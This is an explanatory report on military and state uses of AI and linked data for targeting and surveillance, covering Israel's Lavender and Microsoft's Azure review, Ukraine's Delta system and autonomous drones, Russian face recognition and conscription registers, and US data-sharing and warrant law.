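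The officers' accounts describe all of these conditions. The list was long, most of the people on it mattered little to the military, and reviewers usually checked only that the target was a man. That check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker or a man who had been given a militant's old phone.

But automation bias may not be the main reason the checks were so short. Abraham reports that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the system had chosen someone. If so, the reviewers were following policy, and better training or a clearer screen would have made little difference. An order to examine the raw intelligence would have greatly changed how they checked targets, and it would also have slowed the bombing.

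### Did the rules matter more than the software?

Some of the harm had more to do with what the military permitted than with mistaken identity. In +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, current and former Israeli intelligence officers describe wider permission to bomb non-military targets and looser limits on expected civilian casualties. In the excerpt published by Longreads (2023), one source said the military knew how many civilians a strike on each home would harm. When a strike killed a three-year-old girl, the source said, somebody in the army had decided that her death was acceptable.

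On this account, the girl would still have died even if the software had worked perfectly. Militaries also destroyed cities long before machine learning existed. Critics who focus on Lavender's error rate risk implying that a more accurate Lavender would solve the problem.

However, the same investigation also blames the Gospel, because it generated targets far faster than officers could before. Software raises the number of targets, while the rules determine how many civilians an attacker may kill for each one. Multiplying the two gives the total number of civilians the rules allow an attacker to kill, as another invented example shows.

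| Software | Rules on civilian harm | Strikes | Civilians killed per strike | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Strict | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Yes | Strict | 500 | 2 | 1,000 |
| No | Loose | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Yes | Loose | 500 | 10 | 5,000 |

Either change alone adds 800 deaths. Both together add 4,800, three times the sum of their separate effects. Much of the harm requires both changes, so it makes little sense to ask whether the rules or the software did more. We can still ask what would have prevented it. Strict rules would have cut the deaths by four-fifths, even with the same software.

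The real war may not have followed this pattern. If aircraft or bombs were scarcer than targets, a longer list would have added few strikes. If commanders would have bombed whole districts even without a list, the software would have mattered even less. Nobody outside the military can work out how many deaths each of these causes accounts for without records showing which tools were used for each strike and which rules were in force that day.

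"Where's Daddy?" is the clearest case of military force depending on surveillance. Striking people at home with their families requires a rule that allows it, and doing so routinely also requires knowing when thousands of people come home, which the military learned by tracking phones. The evidence that the combination made a difference is fairly good in this case, though the scale of these strikes is known only from the officers' accounts.

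### How Microsoft came to look

No regulator or court uncovered the call archive. According to +972, Israel's Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. The ministry worried that lawsuits abroad could expose the data or interrupt the service. There is no similar warning in the reporting about the privacy of the people recorded.

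After the Guardian, +972 and AP described the military's use of Azure in early 2025, Microsoft employees protested, and in May one interrupted a speech by the chief executive, Satya Nadella. Sixty investors with shares worth $80 million demanded a review of how the company monitored customers who misused AI. The New Arab reports that a dozen Microsoft employees were fired or arrested after protests.

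In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza. Reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. The Guardian's report of 6 August contradicted that conclusion. Nine days later, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again.

On 25 September, seven weeks after the article appeared, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specified cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry.

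The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* concludes that the first review missed this because the people who knew most about it were the least forthcoming with the reviewers. According to the leaked files, Microsoft engineers understood that the data would include raw intelligence and audio files, and some staff in Israel had served in Unit 8200. Microsoft says it never knew of the surveillance and that Nadella attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting with Sariel. According to internal records seen by the Guardian, Nadella called the partnership critical and suggested that the unit move its data gradually.

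### What the company could and could not see

Microsoft could see from its own business records how much storage the ministry bought, where the servers were and which AI services the ministry used. It could also question its employees and read their emails.

Microsoft did not look at the recordings, because its policy forbids opening customers' files in such an investigation. There is a good argument for that policy, since a cloud company that read its customers' data whenever a newspaper made an accusation would itself be a surveillance risk, and hospitals and newspapers use Azure too. But protecting the customer's privacy also shielded the customer's mass surveillance of other people. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not access.

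Microsoft said in its May statement that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what happened in the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. Its records would not show what an officer did with a transcript or whether the transcript helped put somebody on a target list. The company could enforce its rule against mass surveillance by cutting off its services, but it could not tell whether a strike was lawful.

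Cutting off the service may not have stopped the surveillance either. Military officials told Israeli news outlets that Unit 8200 had backed up the data beforehand and that operations had not suffered, according to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). The officials had an obvious interest in saying so, but other accounts also suggest that the unit could replace Microsoft, which would limit the company's power over what the unit did. The Guardian's sources said that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services, The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* reports. One of +972's sources said that buying servers outright would have been cheaper than using Azure.

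Berger argues that technology companies may nonetheless have to act as a check, since courts tend to defer to governments on national security and agencies under pressure after an attack have strong reasons to collect more data. He acknowledges that nobody elected these companies and that they may cut off a lawful programme as easily as an abusive one. Governments that fear losing access may also build their own systems, which would remove the outside check.

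### What followed in 2026

In October 2025, rights groups complained in Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* that the company had not said which services it had suspended and which remained. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission that processing the data had facilitated war crimes and genocide.

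In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left the company. The Israeli newspaper Globes, cited by The Decoder, reported that his departure followed an inquiry into whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Several other managers reportedly left too.

Microsoft closed its investigation in June. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that the findings of September 2025 still stand and that neither the company nor its lawyers had opened the ministry's content. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national-security contracts, periodic reviews of how its policies apply, and a channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously. It will also re-examine how it manages staff who hold security clearances from foreign governments. That may be the most useful change if the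 first review failed because some employees felt more loyal to the Israeli military than to Microsoft. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) says that the investigation examined such conflicts of loyalty, but Microsoft's summary does not mention them or the departures.

Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI services, including translation. The summary does not name the products Microsoft disabled. The protests have continued. A Microsoft technician in Italy resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and called on colleagues to use their power over the technology they build, according to ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026).

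## Ukraine and Russia: civilian data in a full-scale war

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukrainian civilians began reporting Russian troop movements to their army. The army combined their tips with drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images in Delta, the software it now uses to find Russian forces and direct attacks on them. In Moscow, police have used face-recognition cameras, first to detain protesters and later to find men for the Russian army.

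### How a sighting becomes a strike

In 2014 a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka was flying reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. The drones found targets, but the information reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone before anyone could fire. To remove this delay, the group built Delta, a shared digital map of enemy positions. Méheut and Konovalova (2026) report in the New York Times article *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon* that the army largely resisted the map for years. That changed in 2022, when Delta helped commanders near Kyiv see where the Russian columns were weak. The Ministry of Defence took over the system in 2023.

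In the first year of the war, troops, civilian officials and "vetted bystanders" could use Delta, according to The Japan Times (2022). Other civilians used eVorog ("e-enemy"), a chatbot on the messaging app Telegram. Users prove their identity through Diia, a government app, and then send photos or video of Russian troops (LB.ua, *Ministry of Digital Transformation launched Telegram chatbot “eVoroh”*, 2022). The identity check discourages false reports, but it also links each report to a name, which could endanger people in occupied areas if Russian forces obtained the records.

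The Economist stressed that officials must check these tips against other sources, because the Russians may have left a site or civilians may be living there. It also described ePPO, an app for reporting passing missiles and drones, which helps fighter jets shoot down drones. eVorog has since become less important. By March 2025 it had received more than 660,000 reports, but only hundreds were arriving each week, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainians actively helping Army via enemy spotting chatbot*. By contrast, CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* reports that soldiers were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects to Delta every month in about 2024.

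In the command post that Méheut and Konovalova visited, software drew coloured frames on live drone video: green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces, orange where the two were hard to tell apart, and red for a Russian soldier running along a line of trees. The reporters mention no colour for civilians. A duty officer logged the soldier's coordinates, which put a marker on a map that every nearby unit could see. Within minutes three attack drones were closing in. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams in two other units.

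Each object on the map comes with an image and details of its source, so another unit can contact whoever reported it. This gives an officer something to check, unlike a bare score such as Lavender's.

### What Delta has changed

A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that artillery used to start firing at least 20 minutes after a unit reported an enemy position, and now starts after three to five. This is one officer's estimate, but it fits Aerorozvidka's 2014 finding that the handover between drones and guns was the slowest stage. Delta can also combine sightings that reveal little on their own. In one case it helped a regiment find a hidden Russian artillery crew.

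The official figures are much larger and harder to interpret. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* says that confirmed hits rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. Some of that increase may come from better record-keeping, because the ministry replaced paper reports with a module inside Delta in early 2026. Units also earn rewards for confirmed hits, which gives them a reason to log every one.

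The ministry's totals are also hard to reconcile. It counts 820,000 reports on engagements over the past year. Yet even if the monthly number of hits had stayed at January's level until May, the first half of 2026 would have produced about 729,000. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) gives more than 130,000 for two months of 2025, which brings the number of hits above the number of reports. One report may cover several hits, or the two counts may follow different rules.

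Avengers, Delta's AI platform, searches the video for enemy equipment. Officials say it takes 2.2 seconds on average and is 70% accurate, Euromaidan Press reports. If 70% accuracy means that seven in ten detections are right, a person still has to catch the other three. Good performance at the front, where almost everyone is a soldier, is weak evidence of how the same software would perform in a town, because of the base-rate problem.

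Ukraine trains its detection tools on millions of hours of drone footage. It is also preparing SPECTR, a chatbot that will answer commanders' questions using data from Delta. The ministry says an independent assessment found that Delta meets cybersecurity standards. Such an assessment does not measure how often the system contributes to a mistaken strike.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

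Jamming is a major reason for making drones more autonomous. Onboard image recognition lets a drone carry on after the enemy cuts the radio link to its pilot, when it would otherwise be lost. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), by the weapons expert Amy McAuliffe, describes several degrees of autonomy.

| What people choose | What the software does | Reported example |
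|---|---|---|
| A target | Guides the drone through the last part of its flight | Ukraine hits a probable Russian tank after losing the link, November 2025 |
| An area | Picks the exact point to hit | Russia strikes a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and kills three civilians, July 2026 |
| No target after launch | Finds and attacks a target | Russia's V2U drone; a Ukrainian drone in occupied Crimea |

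The first kind is already common enough for the ministry to buy in bulk. The ministry says successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the beginning of 2026, but gives no starting figure. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a trial of seven manufacturers' systems. Each drone flew 2 kilometres, locked on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and had to hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven manufacturers passed, which required two hits in three attempts. If the attempts were independent, a system that hits only half the time would have an even chance of passing. The ministry mentions no decoys or civilian vehicles in the test.

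The evidence for the last row of the table is weaker. Ukrainian analysts took apart V2U drones recovered in late 2025 and found none of the communications equipment an operator would need. This shows that nobody could steer those drones after launch, but it doesn't show how well the software chose targets. The Crimea claim comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, who gave no date for the strikes and said Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone.

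A third claim is that ten quadcopters killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls this potentially the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people. The claim relies on the account of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer who said operators later flew over the area and found that the drones had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. McAuliffe notes that the drones were reportedly preprogrammed, so they may not have selected their own targets.

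The defence ministry's rules require a person to verify targets in the final stages of an attack. If Fedorov and Kokhanovskyy are right, Ukrainian forces have at least experimented with going beyond that rule. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh calls the requirement an illusion because operators face constant pressure to defer to the machine. Two Ukrainian experts in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* are more cautious about the technology. One expects operators to remain necessary for years, since a drone that makes an error on a 200-kilometre flight could threaten civilians or its own side.

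### Searching for faces

Delta mostly tracks soldiers and equipment on a battlefield. Ukraine's use of face recognition comes closer to mass surveillance, because the American company Clearview AI searches a database of billions of faces, mostly of people who have nothing to do with the war. Clearview told TIME that Ukraine ran at least 350,000 searches in the first 20 months, or about 575 a day. Officials used them to spot infiltrators at checkpoints, help people who had lost their papers, prosecute collaborators, and trace more than 190 children taken to Russia, but none of these uses involves choosing whom to strike.

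By about October 2023, 18 agencies were using the software and had identified more than 230,000 Russian soldiers, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database*. In an early and controversial use, Ukraine scanned the faces of more than 8,600 dead Russians and contacted 582 families, sometimes with a picture of the body, according to IAPP's *Ukraine's use of facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers could backfire* (2022). Analysts feared this would harden Russian support for the war.

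Clearview's chief executive told The Record that users must enter a case number and a type of crime, that an administrator in each agency can review searches, and that the company can withdraw access. The administrator works for the agency being reviewed, so the outside check is Clearview itself, as it was Microsoft in Israel. The interviewer also pointed to a video in which the IT Army, a group of volunteer hackers, seemed to be using Clearview.

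### Moscow's cameras

Moscow introduced street cameras with face recognition in 2017 and 2018. The authorities used them during the pandemic to fine people who broke lockdown, and in 2021 to find people who had protested against the jailing of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, sometimes weeks after the protests, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Digital Gulag*. The network now has more than 180,000 cameras, according to IPI, a press-freedom organisation.

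Officials' assurances did not match what the police were doing. In February 2021 a metro spokesman said that new cameras there would not trace specific individuals. The Moscow Times (2021) also reported that an unnamed law-enforcement official said the same month that police had used face recognition to detain regular protesters before rallies. A Moscow court had rejected an activist's lawsuit against the system in 2020.

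After the full-scale invasion, police used the cameras to stop people before they did anything. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* (2022), citing the Russian rights group of that name, reports that police detained 43 people in the metro, including journalists, on 12 June 2022, a national holiday. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and 28 said officers had indicated that facial recognition identified them, according to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*.

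The search for soldiers followed in the autumn, when President Vladimir Putin ordered a partial mobilisation. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) cites reports of at least seven detentions in Moscow in about a month. That is few for a city of its size, but the figure includes only cases reporters learned of.

A later case shows how accurate facial recognition can still lead to a wrongful detention. In October 2025 police detained a 19-year-old in the metro while he was contesting his draft in court. They took him to a conscription centre, where about 20 other young men were reportedly in the same position. His representative, Oleg Filatchev of the group Civil Alliance of Russia, told The Moscow Times (*Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Drafts*, 2025) that enlistment offices mark men who appeal as draft dodgers.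 On his account, the software recognised the right face but the record attached to it was wrong. If so, appealing makes a man more likely to be detained before a court reviews his case.

### Two conscription registers

Russia's electronic military register is meant to make evasion difficult anywhere, not just where men pass the cameras. Putin signed the law behind it in April 2023, and a group that helps deserters said the system had gone nationwide in May 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System* (2025). The register takes in data from sources that include educational institutions and the interior ministry, and border officers use it to see who has been summoned, according to *Electronic military register*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA).

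In Russia, an electronic summons counts as received once the authorities have sent it, even if the recipient has not read it. IStories (2025) explains that a conscript aged 18 to 30 is banned from leaving the country as soon as the summons is issued. If he has not reported after 20 days, he also loses the right to drive, take out a loan, buy or sell property, or register as self-employed. Like much of the Xinjiang platform, the database needs only simple rules. Because the penalties are automatic, he can contest one only after it has taken effect.

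Enforcement has been patchy. The first reported travel ban came in September 2025, but EUAA's *Delivery of conscription summonses* notes that a group of conscientious objectors doubted the documents, which did not name the enlistment office responsible. In Meduza's *Russia’s conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025), a reader who had left Russia said at the end of that year that the other penalties were effectively nonexistent. An anti-war activist claimed that hackers had paralysed the database for months. Kohanets's *Russia Automatically Bans Men From Leaving Country After Missing Military Enlistment Summons* reports that more men were receiving automatic exit bans by March 2026. The article cites The Moscow Times and was written for a Ukrainian government-backed outlet.

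Ukraine also has a digital register, Oberih, and men can update their details in an app, Reserve+. In some ways Ukraine is stricter than Russia. It bars men liable for service from going abroad, with some exceptions, and can mobilise those aged 25 to 60 (Kravchenko, *The Verkhovna Rada extended martial law and mobilization for another 90 days*). An error in either country's register can send to the front someone who should not be there.

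### The case for building it anyway

Ukraine is fighting a larger enemy on its own soil. If Delta lets a smaller army stop an armoured column outside a city, it protects everyone in that city, along with the courts and elections that critics of military AI want to preserve. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told Méheut and Konovalova that the side able to decide faster will have the advantage. Russia is developing its own equivalent of Delta and already fields the V2U. If Ukraine held back, only the invader would have the technology. Even Hoskins, who thinks human control is largely an illusion, accepts that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever it can.

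This is a persuasive argument for Delta and for drones that can survive jamming. It is hard to ask the country under attack to disarm first while states are still negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. But the argument has to be made separately for each use. Finding a howitzer faster helps to repel an invasion, though it is much less clear that sending a family a photograph of their dead son does. Russia's use of cameras against protesters also gives Ukraine no military reason to do the same.

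Russia can make a similar argument, since any state that conscripts needs a way to deliver summonses and the paper system was easy to dodge. That might justify an electronic notice, but it can't justify detaining a man because he went to court or a journalist because it was a national holiday.

Outsiders can also find out more about what Ukraine is doing than about what Russia is doing. Ukraine's army let New York Times reporters into its command posts, and the government-backed UNITED24 published Hoskins's criticism, while much of the reporting on Russia's register comes from outlets in exile. But journalists who visit with the army's permission have no power to stop what they report.

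### When the emergency ends

Ukraine's emergency powers have a time limit. On 26 October 2026 parliament extended martial law for another 90 days, to 29 January 2027, by 293 votes, according to UNN's *Parliament supported the extension of martial law in Ukraine* (2026). It was the 21st such vote. Martial law allows the authorities to restrict movement and assembly, and it suspends elections, according to h.ua's *Рада продовжила воєнний стан і загальну мобілізацію до 29 січня 2027 року* (2026). The deputies who renew it therefore also postpone the election in which they could lose their seats, though a fair vote would be very hard to hold during an invasion. When martial law ends depends partly on other governments, because President Volodymyr Zelensky has said that it can end only when Ukraine has security guarantees, as reported in Gândul's *Ucraina prelungeşte legea marţială şi mobilizarea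 generală până în ianuarie 2027* (2026).

The 90-day limit applies to martial law, but Delta's records need not expire with it, and CSIS reports that data is never deleted from the system. Since August 2024 Delta has also been the official system of the whole defence sector, which includes the border guard and the National Police. Sharing the system helps them work together in wartime, but in peacetime it could leave a police force with access to a military surveillance platform, and it is unclear what would limit that access. Moscow's cameras are a warning, since they outlasted the lockdowns they helped enforce and the police found other uses for them.

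Some of the data is also leaving Ukraine. An agreement of 24 August 2026 gives Britain access to the Avengers database for training AI models. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a defence source who said Britain might use it for "decision support and target identification functions". In November, Militarnyi's *Germany First to Gain Access to Ukraine’s DELTA System* (2026) reported that Germany would be the first country to gain access to Delta itself. If Ukraine's parliament decides after the war to delete the footage, any British models already trained on it will be unaffected.

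## The United States: linked government databases and soldiers at home

US federal agencies hold tax returns, medical claims, benefit records and border photographs on most of the population, but for decades they largely kept these records apart. After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of tax information under President Richard Nixon, Congress restricted what the tax authority could share, and the Privacy Act of 1974 limited the sharing of personal records more generally. Since 2025 the administration of President Donald Trump has linked many of these records and sent soldiers into several American cities. There is plenty of evidence for both, but very little that the government uses the linked records to decide where to send soldiers.

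### Joining the records

On 20 March 2025 Trump signed *Executive Order 14243* (White House, 2025) against "information silos". He told agency heads to give designated officials full access to unclassified records and to drop guidance that hindered sharing. The order also called for the federal government to have "unfettered access" to data from state programmes it helps to fund, even if a private company stored the data.

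The White House argues in *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025) that this will stop waste, fraud and abuse. An agency that sees only one state's records can't easily tell when someone is claiming the same benefit in two states. The order applies only as far as existing law allows, and it does not mention immigration. POGO, a watchdog group, argues that the order nonetheless helps deportations at the expense of privacy and goes against good data security.

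The clearest case of tax data reaching immigration officers came under a separate agreement. In summer 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the last known addresses of 1.28 million people. The IRS handed over 47,289, just under 4%, before a judge stopped it. Tax law lets the IRS share an address for a specific criminal investigation if ICE supplies the address it already has and explains why it needs the information. According to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*, the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real postcode. MundoNow's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026) adds that ICE named the same person as the contact for all 1.28 million cases. Reviewing them at one minute each would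 have taken that person more than ten years of full-time work.

Two panels of the D.C. Circuit appeals court have ruled on the IRS sharing information with ICE. In February 2026, one panel refused to stop the sharing because the law allows the IRS to disclose addresses in response to a valid request. FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE* notes that the judges declined to rule on the agreement itself. On 8 September, another panel upheld an order blocking the procedure because it let invalid requests through. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review".

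The September ruling still allows the IRS to answer proper requests. The judges also warned that officials who wilfully and illegally disclose tax data face civil and criminal penalties, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. Pillard called the government's complaint that the order hindered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

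In June 2025 officials also gave the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Twenty states sued, and in August a federal judge in California barred ICE from using their residents' data. In December, however, the judge decided that ICE could use basic details such as addresses and immigration status.

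### From a database to a doorstep

ICE officers manage their cases using software from Palantir, the data company that also builds Maven for the Pentagon. In April 2025 ICE added about $30 million to Palantir's contract for a system called ImmigrationOS. The system was meant to help officers choose whom to deport first, record who had left voluntarily, and follow each case from arrest to removal.

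In January 2026 the technology news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, from its user guide. Officers see possible deportation targets on a map and can open a file on each one, with a score for how likely the address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department. The score rates only the address, whereas Lavender's score in Gaza rated whether a person belonged on the list, so a high score could send officers to the right house for somebody they had no grounds to arrest. Palantir has denied building a master database of Americans and says its customers control their data.

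ICE officers can also identify people on the street with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a face with government photographs, including those taken at the border. According to Homeland Security documents published by 404 Media, people cannot refuse a scan, and the department keeps the photos for 15 years. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told him that officers could trust a match over a birth certificate. Relying on any face search that much is risky. In one Oregon case, according to testimony reported by 404 Media, the app gave two different names for the same woman.

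### What requires a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search someone's home or phone. In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people lose most of this protection for information they give to a company, such as a bank. That rule matters more now because companies hold more information about people.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court made an exception for phone location records. The FBI had obtained 127 days of these records on a robbery suspect, Timothy Carpenter, from his phone companies without a warrant. The court held, by five votes to four, that getting seven days or more of such records was a search. The majority called its ruling narrow and did not address surveillance for national security.

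They also did not say whether an agency could buy similar records. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* quotes an internal memo in which the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, concluded that *Carpenter* did not require a warrant for data that anyone could buy. The agency set some limits on itself. It told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that its staff needed special permission to search the American part of the data and had done so five times in two and a half years.

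Intelligence agencies have two other ways to obtain Americans' data. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect the messages of foreigners abroad, with the help of American companies, without a warrant for each person. Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, covers most other spying abroad. Under both, agencies also collect the data of Americans in contact with foreigners.

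| How the government gets the data | Does a court approve it? | What happens to Americans' data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warrant | Yes, for each search | Police get data on a named suspect or place |
| Section 702 | Only the general rules, once a year | Agencies keep messages to and from foreign targets, and the FBI can search them by an American's name |
| Executive Order 12333 | No | Agencies follow rules approved by the attorney general |
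| Purchase from a broker | No | Agencies get whatever the broker sells |

*All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten written during the argument over AI companies' military contracts, points out that officials use "collecting" in an unusual sense. It says the government may gather Americans' messages in bulk if it is looking for something else, and that the restrictions apply mainly when it searches them. For data the government buys, it says, there is often no limit on searching either. Like Schneier, it predicts that AI will remove the practical limit that human labour used to set. It also says AI could give every citizen a score for presumed loyalty, but offers no evidence that an agency has tried this.

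### The law that lapsed while the collection went on

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Congress that Section 702 had helped to disrupt terrorist attacks and kidnappings and to trace the Chinese origins of fentanyl ingredients. NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026) reports that, by the government's account, most articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing draw on Section 702.

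The dispute is mostly about what the FBI does afterwards. In *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a blog post in favour of a warrant requirement, Locke Step cites a 2022 surveillance court opinion listing more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. Their targets included people arrested at the George Floyd protests, suspects in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign, so the abuse didn't follow one party's interests.

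The FBI now reports far better figures, and a government fact sheet of March 2026 put its compliance at 98.9%. But eight days earlier, the surveillance court had objected to filters that let analysts narrow results down to one American's messages without the approval and records that a search requires. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that the government left such searches out of its audits. As a hypothetical example, if the FBI logged 1,000 searches and 989 followed the rules, its reported compliance would be 98.9%. If its analysts also made 200 improper searches that nobody logged, the true figure would be 989 out of 1,200, or 82%.

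Nobody outside the government can work out the real number, because the court's opinion is still secret. The law required officials to publish it or a summary by 13 September. In late October, Wyden and fellow Democratic senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of hiding the opinion, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

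By then Section 702 had expired. In June, the House voted down a short extension by 218 to 198. Some Republicans wanted a warrant requirement, while Democrats objected to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting intelligence chief. Engadget's *Congress lets decades-old spying law lapse amid Trump's controversial DNI nomination* reports that Democrats feared he would use the data for political ends. Collection continued after the lapse because the court had already approved it until March 2027. Pulte's successor, Jay Clayton, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he still wanted a renewal soon in case companies refused to cooperate.

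Supporters of Section 702 are now trying to renew it before the newly elected Congress sits in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, says it will pass this year only as part of a larger bill. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, reform groups object that this would deny members a separate vote on warrants.

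The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body with access to classified programmes, would normally help Congress judge such claims. In 2023 a majority of its members recommended that the FBI get a court's approval before searching surveillance data for information about Americans. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with one member. It needs three to act formally. A judge ruled two of the removals unlawful that May, but an appeals court suspended his decision.

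### How lawful records add up

Suppose that an agency wants to know where Anna, an invented resident of a large city, has been for the past six months. It could get a warrant and ask her phone company. Or it could combine three sets of records that it already holds or can buy:

| Records | What they contain | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| A broker's location data | Where 1,000,000 phones have been | Names |
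| Driving licences | Names and home addresses | Movements |
| Payroll reports | Names and employers | Movements |

The licence and payroll records show where Anna lives and works. In the broker's data, 100 phones spend the night on her block, and 500 of the million spend working hours at her workplace. If where people live has nothing to do with where they work, the expected number of her 99 neighbours' phones that also go to her workplace is

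99 × 500 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.05.

So there is about a 95% chance that Anna's phone is the only one that fits. If it is, the agency can follow it to a cancer clinic, a lawyer's office and a political meeting. The agency then has the kind of history that *Carpenter* protects, though no single set of records contained it and no judge saw a request.

The principle holds up in real data, which is messier because neighbours often share an employer and people leave their phones at home. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people whose phone records it examined.

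The match is also less reliable than it looks when an agency runs it on everybody. If the agency tried to identify a million people this way, nearly 50,000 of them would have at least one neighbour whose phone fitted equally well. None of this needs AI. Much of the work in Xinjiang also relied on ordinary database queries. AI would help more with the next step, such as reading the messages of everyone who went to the meeting.

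### When the whole is a search and the parts are not

One legal answer to this problem, the mosaic theory, holds that a collection of observations can be a search even if none of them is a search on its own. The D.C. Circuit adopted it in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), after police had used a GPS device to follow a suspected drug dealer's car for 28 days. The judges reasoned that a stranger might see one of his trips but would not see all of them, and that a month of trips shows habits that a single trip does not. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 2012 on the narrower ground that police had physically attached the device to the car, but five justices suggested that tracking someone for that long was itself a search.

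Ross McNutt, a former Air Force officer, helped develop aircraft cameras that let analysts in Iraq trace the people behind a roadside bomb by running the footage backwards. His company later offered the same method to American police. From May to October 2020, its planes photographed about 90% of Baltimore once a second, for up to 12 hours a day when the weather allowed. Each person appeared only as a dot, but after a shooting, analysts could follow the dots from the scene and use street cameras and number-plate readers to identify the people.

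In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit ruled 8–7 that using this footage without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. The police argued that a dot doesn't identify anyone. The majority replied that people go home at night, so anyone who can follow a dot over several days can usually work out whose it is, much as the agency did with Anna's phone. The dissenters thought the court was taking a useful tool away from a city with one of the country's worst murder rates. The city had already ended the flights, so the ruling matters mainly as a precedent in the five states the court covers.

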